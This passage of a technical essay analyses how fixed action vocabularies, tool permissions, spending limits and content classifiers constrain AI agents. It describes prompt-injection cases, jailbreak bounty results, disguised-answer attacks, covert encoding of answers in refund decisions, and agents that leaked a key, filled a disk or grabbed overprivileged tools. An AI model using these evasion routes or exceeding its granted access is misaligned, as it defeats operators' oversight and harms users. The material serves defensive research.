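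The proof shows that such reasoning depends on the input only through a few counts, such as the number of 1s. A constant-depth circuit can compute these counts and look up the final answer in a table, so the reasoning can't compute anything that the circuit can't, however many steps are written.

This does not contradict the universality proofs, because the software loop in those proofs does the difficult part, which is keeping track of the position in the text. Llama 4 only ever receives two symbols and the list of rules. The models that Kraus and colleagues consider have to find the relevant symbol themselves in a text that keeps getting longer. Their proof also concerns only guaranteed success at all lengths, so a real model might still succeed at every length that matters in practice.

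Kraus and colleagues then show how to restore universality by adding an unlimited supply of symbols, which they call signposts. Each cell of the tape gets its own signpost, so the model can refer to a cell by name instead of counting. The model also records a value only when it changes, along with the old value, and can work out the current value by comparing how many changes went in each direction. With both devices, a model can learn to imitate any Turing machine, again under idealised training. The length of its reasoning is proportional to the machine's running time, which is far more efficient than sending a star round a circle.

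Their experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained models with 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. Recording changes let the models tell whether a string contained an even number of 1s at twice the training length, while an ordinary format failed. Signposts let the models track shuffles of five objects at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. These figures come from the three best training runs for each format, so a typical run was probably worse. Three larger models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, also generally did better when their prompts used numbers as signposts.

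These results suggest that a model that has to reason in its restricted outputs may run out of names for the things it needs to track, a limitation that the universality proofs do not show. Kraus and colleagues note that half as many signposts as there are positions in the model's window would be enough. For a window of 100,000 tokens, that is 50,000 signposts, while the refund assistant's schema has 603 outputs in total. The model could build longer names from several outputs, but their theorem does not guarantee that it would learn to use them reliably. The model avoids this problem if it can reason in unrestricted text first and use the small vocabulary only for its answer.

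Users can get useful work out of a few permitted outputs much more easily without universal computation. For example, a customer could include a yes-or-no chemistry question in a complaint and ask the assistant to approve the refund if the answer is yes. The model would use its own knowledge to answer, and the customer would infer the answer from the refund decision. A well-trained model might ignore the request, though.

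A model can therefore often do useful work through an encoding, but the universality proofs don't support this premise. They show that small outputs can serve as steps in an algorithm that somebody else has written, whereas the customer benefits from what the model has learned and gets each answer in a single call. The shop can limit this use by capping the number of complaints. If it accepts three per order, the decisions and amounts can carry at most about 28 bits.

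## Fixed action vocabularies and what can be reached with them

Capping the number of complaints also caps the money that the refund assistant can pay out. The maximum payout is easy to calculate because the assistant performs only one kind of operation. Many agents can perform dozens, and the effect of one often depends on the ones before it, so a developer has to work out what a series of permitted actions could cause.

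An action consists of a name and its arguments, as in `refund(order 4471, 35 euros)`. Developers use roughly three kinds of action vocabulary: choices from a fixed list in an environment they know completely, tools with typed arguments, and general primitives such as mouse clicks and shell commands.

### What a vocabulary can reach

The reach of a vocabulary is the set of states that sequences of permitted actions can produce from a given starting state. A state includes everything the developer cares about, such as bank balances, files or the positions of aircraft. The reach contains the starting state itself, every state that one permitted action can produce from it, every state that a second permitted action can produce from those, and so on. If chance or other people also affect the outcome, an action has several possible results, and the reach includes all of them.

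What a system can do with a fixed set of actions depends on what those actions control, not just on how many there are. A thermostat that accepts every tenth of a degree from 5 to 30 has 251 settings, but no sequence of them does anything except heat the room or let it cool. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, and if it controls an ordinary computer, they are enough to write a novel, empty a bank account or erase the disk.

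An AI system can also become able to do more while its vocabulary stays the same. Suppose "escalate" puts a complaint in an employee's queue, and the shop later connects it to software that immediately sends a replacement. The refund assistant still has 603 outputs, but now it can send customers free lamps. A developer therefore has to check a vocabulary again whenever anything that acts on its outputs changes.

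Reach is an upper limit on what a system can bring about, and a particular model may achieve far less. For example, a chess beginner has the same legal moves as a grandmaster but is much less able to win with them.

### Five advisories for an aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its neural-network version can output only five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The inputs are seven numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Engineers split the job among 45 networks, each with 300 neurons.

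Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), including that most of them never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs in a stated range, not just those that somebody tests. The proofs were feasible because the networks are small and take only a few numbers with known limits as inputs.

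The environment also limits what the system can reach. Issuing one advisory per second for a minute allows 5^60, or about 10^42, possible sequences. But the aircraft can only fly on or turn at one of two rates in either direction, so every sequence leaves it within the distance it can cover in a minute. The proved properties concern single advisories, so to show that two aircraft never collide, an engineer also needs a model of how each one moves and what the other pilot might do.

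The first version of the refund assistant can also lead to so few outcomes after one complaint that the shop can check them all. But the shop cannot prove a property like the aircraft one, such as that the assistant always approves a refund for a lamp that arrived broken, because it would have to define which complaints that rule covers.

### Tools with typed arguments

Most agents act through tools, and the number of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A growing share of these tools make changes instead of only reading information.

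The reach of a tool depends on its argument types and on what the tool does with the values. Consider four tools:

- `refund(order, amount)`, where the amount is a whole number up to 200
- `send_email(address, text)`
- `query(text)`, which passes the text to a database as a command
- `run(text)`, which passes the text to the computer's command line

A vocabulary with one tool can let an AI system do more than a vocabulary with a thousand, because tools differ in how much they can do. A shop can list every refund that a refund tool could issue, but the effect of an email depends on who reads it. A database tool may be able to delete every order the shop has ever received, depending on its permissions, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands can do anything that the computer's user account can do.

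Robots also show how little the number of actions matters. Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 controls a robot arm by writing tokens. Each action is a string of eight numbers: one ends the task, three move the hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper. The last seven numbers each have 256 possible values, so there are about 10^17 possible actions at every step. During robot tasks, the decoder permits only tokens that represent these numbers, which is a form of constrained decoding. Despite the number of possible actions, an arm bolted to a table can affect only what it can touch or throw. The effect of an action also depends on whether a sponge or a kitchen knife is within reach, and the action format is the same for both.

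Newer robot models pack more into each token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) compresses a short stretch of movement into a few tokens, much as JPEG compresses an image. This makes it easier to train models for fast, precise movements. But one token no longer corresponds to one movement, so a rule such as "never lift the hand above shoulder height" is hard to enforce by masking tokens. The robot's software has to decode the movement before checking it.

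### Mouse, keyboard and shell

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and operates a computer roughly as a person would. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets such an agent click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts, and also gives it a command line on the same machine. This list of actions is about as short as the one for ACAS Xu, but it lets the agent do nearly everything the logged-in user can do.

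*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measures how much of that reach current models can use. It contains 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guide, collecting receipts from emails and bank records, copying personal details from an earlier claim and entering everything in an old web portal. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Across the models studied, four simple operations made up 80% of actions: clicks (27.4%), terminal commands (24.7%), keyboard shortcuts (14.0%) and waiting (13.9%).

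The benchmark reports two scores that are easy to confuse. Full completion, as Epoch AI defines it, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that it passes. The best results in the original paper, with up to 500 steps per task, were:

| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
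| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

Scores have risen since June. Steel's leaderboard lists 31.4% full completion for Claude Opus 5, from an independent run by the company Snorkel. Most developers publish only the partial score, which is higher. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Small differences between models mean little, because Yutori sells a competing agent and some of the partial scores cover only a subset of the tasks that runs offline.

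The tasks can be done with this action vocabulary, since people completed them with a mouse and keyboard while checking the benchmark. The agents mostly failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Such failures aren't a dependable safety measure, because the next model may not have them.

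The agents also did things nobody had asked for, using only clicks and commands in the permitted vocabulary. One uploaded a software project and published a secret access key along with it. Another noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB left and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

A rule about clicks could hardly have prevented this. A click on the same point on the screen might open a menu or transfer money, depending on what the page shows then. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call it nonsensical to write security policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the requests a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website a request, which shows whether the agent is reading a page or deleting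 an account. The rules then apply to a vocabulary of web requests, though the people who run each website have to help explain what the requests mean.

### Tool calls in JSON or in code

Agents usually request a tool by writing a JSON object, but they can also write a program that calls the tools as functions. A JSON call is much easier for a developer to check than a program, so it would be useful to know how much an agent loses by writing JSON.

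Early evidence suggested that agents can do much less when they must call tools in a fixed format instead of writing code. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models 82 tasks that typically required several tools. Twelve of the models did best, or tied for best, when they wrote their actions in Python. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with a fixed text format and 52.4% with JSON. A program can repeat a call for every item in a list or pass one tool's result straight to the next, whereas an agent using JSON has to go back to the model each time.

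Newer models show a much smaller difference. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON and Python in 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between November 2024 and July 2026. The comparison used 309 questions from BFCL v4, a public test. A model got a question right if it made every required call with the right arguments.

Eleven of the 14 models were at least as accurate with Python as with JSON, but the average accuracy across all 14 was 77.0% with Python and 78.6% with JSON. Three OpenAI models lowered the Python average by losing about 20 to 27 points each. They wrote the code for a line break as visible characters, which made their longer scripts crash. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with Python and 78.0% with JSON. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 4 to 5 points either way for most models, so only the largest gains, of 10.6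 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, are clear.

Another test had 52 questions in which one call depends on the result of another. Only six of the 14 models were more accurate with Python than with JSON, though writing a program should help most on such questions. Seven were less accurate and one did equally well. Patel and colleagues write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with Python as with JSON in every additional test, but their own results show Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with Python. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error are as large as 13 points either way, and the researchers advise against relying on results for individual models.

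The tools in this study were also stand-ins that only returned their arguments. If a question asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length, the script called the circumference tool but calculated the circumference itself. A real agent couldn't do this with a value it has to look up, such as a bank balance.

With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 could make 70 independent calls at once, but it began to leave some out at 72 and never made the full set at 100. With Python, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with either format, so the limit seems to come from the model or its service rather than from JSON in general.

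Both formats offered the same tools, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the interface. It doesn't show that an agent would work as well with half its tools. The interface can still affect safety, because the scripts ran in an ordinary shell process. Unless the developer isolates that process from the rest of the machine, a script can also read files or open network connections, and the list of tools no longer determines what the agent can reach.

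### Ten refunds of 200 euros

The shop's payment program refuses any refund above 200 euros, but it can approve ten refunds of 200 euros and pay out 2,000 euros without breaking this rule. A limit on each action doesn't limit the total if the assistant can take any number of actions.

To fix this, the program can keep a running total S and pay a refund a only if

a ≤ 200 and S + a ≤ B,

where B is the most that it may pay altogether. With B = 1,000, it pays five refunds of 200 euros and refuses the sixth.

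Deciding what S should count is harder. If it counts refunds per conversation, a customer can start another conversation, and if it counts them per customer, a fraudster can open more accounts. Neither tactic gets around a limit of 1,000 euros a day for the whole shop, but that limit still allows 365,000 euros a year. It also lets one fraudster use up the day's budget early, leaving no refunds for honest customers until the next day. The shop probably needs several limits at once, and an employee who can raise them.

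Simultaneous requests can also break a spending limit. Suppose 200 euros remain, and two copies of the assistant each request a 200-euro refund at the same moment. If both checks read the total before either payment changes it, both pass, and the shop overspends by 200 euros. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. The survey notes that this system's guarantee assumes it admits actions one at a time.

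A combination of permitted actions can do harm even if nothing adds up to a large number. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer's file and to send an email, but an email sent after reading the file can leak its contents. A rule against this has to depend on what the agent has already done, for example by blocking outside emails once it has read anything confidential.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes the system with session budgets, tested it on AgentDojo, the same public benchmark used for FIDES. To imitate a model under an attacker's full control, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. They observed no successful data theft in 609 combinations of a task and an attack. Because the attack came at a single point, the result is weak evidence about an attacker who spreads the harm over hundreds of small permitted actions.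 Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

### Least privilege

Computer security has an old principle called least privilege, which is that each part of a system should have only the authority it needs for its current task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. A developer can apply the principle at four levels:

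| Level | Possible rule for this task | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent can comment but not delete | Comments on every issue |
| Call | It can comment only once | One comment on the wrong issue |
| Argument | The issue number must be 745 | Private information in the comment |
| Data | The comment can't contain text from private sources | A false or rude comment |

A least-privilege rule has to mention at least the task. If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. This weakens the appeal of output restrictions, which was that they need not mention the task or the input. A person or program has to derive the rule from each new request, and a program that derives it from the whole conversation may also read text that an attacker wrote.

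*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the principle to tools. Its system hides every risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised it. An agent that is only summarising an email can't forward it, because the forwarding tool isn't on its list. If the user later asks to send a reply, the sending tool appears once somebody has confirmed the recipient. In the paper's own benchmark, no injected instruction caused a call to a hidden high-risk tool, but the protection failed when the attacker's text was allowed to set the variable that records the confirmation. Hiding tools also doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a tool once it is available, and the system misses dangerous combinations of tools because it rates each tool's risk separately.

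*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 simulated situations to test whether capable models choose the narrower tool by themselves. Each situation offered three narrow tools and three needlessly powerful ones, all of which could do the job. For a question about the user's calendar, for example, one tool might read the calendar and another the whole workspace, including emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed with a temporary error.

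Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of cases while an untried narrow one was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The behavior became much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 cases, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The stronger models mostly did this less often, but a developer who wants to rule it out still has to remove the powerful tools.

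### A finite vocabulary with a deterministic check

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose letting an agent affect anything important only through a fixed vocabulary of actions. They define the vocabulary by a finite set of action types, a type system for the arguments, a set of policy rules, and a function σ that returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, given its arguments and the context. Their example for a research assistant has six actions: search, read a document, summarise it, write to memory, send an email, and declassify, which releases confidential information for a stated use.

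Each action goes through three steps:

1. The model proposes an action from the list.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, computes σ from facts such as the user's identity and the labels on the data.
3. If the answer is "allow", a trusted program turns the proposal into a real tool call.

Suppose a downloaded paper contains hidden instructions to email a secret key to an attacker. The model may follow them and propose the email. The software denies the action because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it. No wording in the paper can change this, because σ doesn't interpret the paper. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no model output can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies, provided that the software is correct and every privileged action passes through it.

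The guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent with permission to email colleagues can still send them false results. It also depends on what arguments the tools accept. If the list contained the `run(text)` tool, a finite set of tools would still allow an unlimited range of actions. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and exclude free-form execution. They reply to critics who find the list too restrictive that a developer can add any legitimate operation to it. That answer works for a research assistant with six actions, but it is less convincing for a programming agent, whose job is to write and run new code.

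Bhattarai and Vu set targets for their design, including wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of actions and lowering task success by less than 10%, but they don't measure whether it meets them. Researchers have measured such effects for other designs that check calls, arguments or data, mostly on AgentDojo.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares a tool filter, which decides at the start which tools a task needs, with its own method, which checks every call against written policies. The filter reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%, and NOMOS reduced them to zero. NOMOS also lost fewer ordinary tasks, though the difference was only six runs out of 48 per condition. Checking each call can allow a tool's harmless uses, whereas a filter has to keep or remove the whole tool. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) finds no loss of ordinary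 tasks from the same kind of filter with an older GPT-4o model. That agent completed 69.7% of 76 ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases.

CaMeL controls both the calls and the data. One model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text. When the program runs, every value carries a record of what the agent may do with it. An email can supply a date for a meeting, but it can't add a step to the program. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also quotes figures for Progent, which checks calls and their arguments.

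| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed without it (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, in *NOMOS* | 79.2 | 58.3 |
| NOMOS | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| Progent | 79.4 | 76.3 |
| CaMeL | 84 | 77 |

Only the first two rows come from the same experiment, so the table doesn't show that Progent reduces performance less than NOMOS does. It does suggest that a well-designed restriction lowers an agent's performance on these tasks by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. That loss is real, but far smaller than it would be if restricting actions made a general agent useless. AgentDojo's tasks are short, though, and an agent that works for hours may run into a rule more often.

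Besides making some tasks fail, these defences can use many tokens. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini, while Progent used 2.60 million. Some of the lost usefulness also seems hard to avoid. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how the number of agents, their connections and their tools affect how much usefulness is lost under such rules, and concludes that a better arrangement recovers only part of it. To recover more, a developer has to allow exceptions, such as the declassify action in Bhattarai and Vu's list. An agent that can use that action freely could declassify the secret key and then email it, so the developer has to decide who may approve each use.

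## Content filters and the limits of judging outputs by meaning

The shop needs a content filter to check what the refund assistant's note says to a customer, because rules about tools, arguments and labels don't cover the note's meaning. AI companies already run such filters, mainly to stop chatbots from explaining how to make chemical or biological weapons. The best filters block most known attacks with little overhead. They still make mistakes, and computer scientists have proved that no filter can enforce some rules without error.

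### How a classifier learns to judge text

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that scores how likely a text is to belong to some category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise dangerous material. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

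A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. To vary these examples, the researchers used software to translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them in ways attackers are known to use. They added harmless texts from contractors, then trained language models to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. If a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

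One classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a user asks about cleaning products. The estimate might be 0.02 after the first sentence and 0.10 after the second, then jump to 0.70 when the text turns to poisonous gases. The user would see only the text up to that point.

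A stopped answer doesn't resume, so one high score in the middle has the same effect as a high score at the end. The later part of the training therefore increasingly uses the highest score so far instead of the current one. The software also can't take back what the user has already read. Waiting for the finished text would make it easier to judge, but the user would have to wait too.

A lower threshold blocks more forbidden text and more permitted text. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and chose the ones that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals within set limits. On longer conversations, for example, the filters could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points.

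The software around a classifier also has to work. In one test, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester appeared to have beaten the classifiers completely but had only benefited from this error.

### One forbidden output in 100,000

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it blocks an output, because forbidden outputs are rare. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is forbidden and the filter blocks 0.1% of permitted ones. Among 10 million outputs, 100 are forbidden, and the filter blocks about 10,000 permitted ones, or 100 for each forbidden output.

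Let r be the share of outputs that are forbidden, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of permitted outputs that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is then

r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f).

If the filter in the example catches 95% of forbidden outputs, fewer than 1% of the outputs it blocks are forbidden. To raise that share to half, it could wrongly block no more than about 1 in 105,000 permitted outputs.

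This may be acceptable if a wrong block delays a user by a minute and a missed one could help somebody build a weapon. It would be much less acceptable if the company automatically suspended every flagged user, since about 99 in 100 of them would have done nothing wrong. Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the average rate can be low while the rate for chemistry students is much higher.

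### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

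A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. It blocked more than 95% of computer-generated attacks held out from its training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

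If a filter blocks 95% of attacks, someone with 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. But a complicated project needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project has 20 steps, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

This calculation assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. That assumption fails when an attacker has found one method that works on nearly every question, which researchers call a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore tests mainly for these. Its later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a participant in a bug bounty programme found one that worked against the first generation.

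Much of the protection came from filtering prompts. On a sample of the testers' queries, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. These figures don't show how well the output classifier would have worked alone.

### A filter that also reads the prompt

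Testers later got past the first-generation classifiers by making the model disguise its answers. Some of these answers looked harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier didn't receive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. The same answer can pass after one prompt and be blocked after another, so this restriction now depends on the input as well as the output.

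The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because they lead to a check by the exchange classifier instead of a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. For each token, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

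In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges sent to the second classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

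| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Ordinary queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final system clearly saves a lot of compute. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The gain in protection is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaches, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took considerable effort and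 automated tools.

Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. But the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and compared with that, the reduction is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

A filter can reduce harm even when an attacker gets past it, because a model tends to answer less accurately when its answers are disguised. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of graduate-level science while applying two of the testers' methods. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They find the size of the difference between the two methods worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

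Other companies have developed similar systems. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds and a more compute-intensive language model that judges only the texts scoring between them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive classifier only if it does. Companies increasingly depend on such filters to release their most capable models. Sharma and colleagues say they aim to allow wide access to models with advanced scientific abilities, some of which could also help people build weapons.

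### Form against meaning

Training may never be able to eliminate disguised answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a rule about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes, depends on the reader as well as the text, unlike a rule about form. For example, encrypted instructions are as useful as plain ones to someone with the key.

Their argument makes three assumptions:

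1. The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
2. If a text is forbidden, so is a coded version of it for a reader who can decode it.
3. The filter doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. For any permitted output, there is a reversible code that turns some forbidden text into that output. The reader might know this code, so by the second assumption the filter should forbid the output too. So the only consistent policies are to forbid everything or permit everything, even if output length is limited.

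The shop's note "Your lamp will arrive on Tuesday" could therefore stand for another customer's card number, but a filter that blocked it for this reason would have to block every other note too. The proof's standard is very demanding, because an output counts as forbidden if anybody might be able to decode forbidden content from it. Some codes are also harmless. If a code is just a list that pairs one innocent sentence with one set of instructions, anyone who has the list already has the instructions. The danger comes from short, general codes that work for any text.

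The model must also be able to use the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 often couldn't, although a model connected to a code interpreter might. Claude Opus 4's loss of accuracy suggests that disguise still made models perform worse in 2025.

The proof is also limited to filters that see only the output. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the output might notice the instructions for encoding the output. Glukhov and colleagues respond that a prompt can contain a program, and that a filter may only be able to find out what the program does by running it.

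They do accept that limiting the system to a list of texts approved in advance, like the shop's prepared notes, prevents unexpected outputs. Even then, a user may be able to combine harmless outputs into something harmful.

### When a filter without errors can exist

Amer and colleagues' preprint addresses the narrower question of when an error-free filter can exist, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume that the forbidden outputs are a fixed set of strings, regardless of who reads them, and that the model can produce every finite string. They prove that such a filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program always finishes and correctly reports whether any given string is forbidden.

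For one half of the proof, a program that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose an error-free filter exists. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, we run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces w. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. We then give the filter w and the prompt that led to it, and its verdict is the answer. This works for any string, so the policy is decidable.

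If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it error-free, which is impossible. A filter that never lets a forbidden string through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof covers any program, including a language model, however intelligent it is.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but many rules about what a program will do are not. Suppose a coding assistant writes scripts, and an error-free filter blocks exactly those that would delete a file. Somebody could then use the filter to find out whether any given program P ever stops:

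1. They write a script that first runs P in a simulation where it can't touch any real files.
2. If P stops, the script deletes a file. If P never stops, the script never gets that far.
3. They give the script to the filter, which blocks it exactly if P stops.

This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the filter can't exist. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such filter can exist for any rule about the results that programs compute, unless all programs satisfy the rule or none do. Glukhov and colleagues had already applied this theorem to language models. Amer and colleagues adapt it to the actions a program performs, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

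Requiring scripts to follow a certain format doesn't help unless the format also limits what they can compute. If every script had to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, the filter could succeed by running each script somewhere safe. It could also enforce a weaker rule, such as that no script may delete a file within its first million steps.

Amer and colleagues prove similar results for two other policies. No filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one, which follows from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. If a message's recipient carries out any program it receives exactly and has unlimited time and memory, no filter can identify every message that would lead the recipient to a harmful action. People do not meet these conditions, and Amer and colleagues point out that they have not proved anything about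 persuasion.

### Limited outputs and average errors

The theorem does not apply directly to real chatbots, because their outputs have a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, and a table could in principle list the correct verdict for each. For the refund assistant's note of up to 200 characters, the table would need about 10^395 rows, so nobody could write it down. A shorter program might give the same verdicts, but the theorem doesn't settle whether one exists. However, Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, no single method can construct the right filter for every maximum length.

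The universality proofs don't close this gap, because they need only a few hundred different outputs. The theorem requires a model that can produce every string, or at least every string that a particular proof relies on.

The theorem also does not set a minimum error rate for filters in practice. Suppose 99.9% of the assistant's notes come from a set of a million common ones. A filter that passes the permitted notes in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden note through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of notes. Such a filter exists for every policy, decidable or not, but building it requires someone to judge the million notes correctly.

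A low average doesn't protect against people who look for the mistakes, however. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per use. If α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least damage this causes, the expected loss is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, who has a 5% chance of causing 10 million euros of damage, the expected damage from attacks is 5 euros per use, no matter how accurate the filter is on all other uses. Tests with determined attackers therefore provide information that an average error rate can't.

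### Filters that would take too long

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that an error-free filter can be too slow to be useful, even where the theorem of Amer and colleagues allows one. Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that somebody can lock quickly but nobody else can open without a long calculation.

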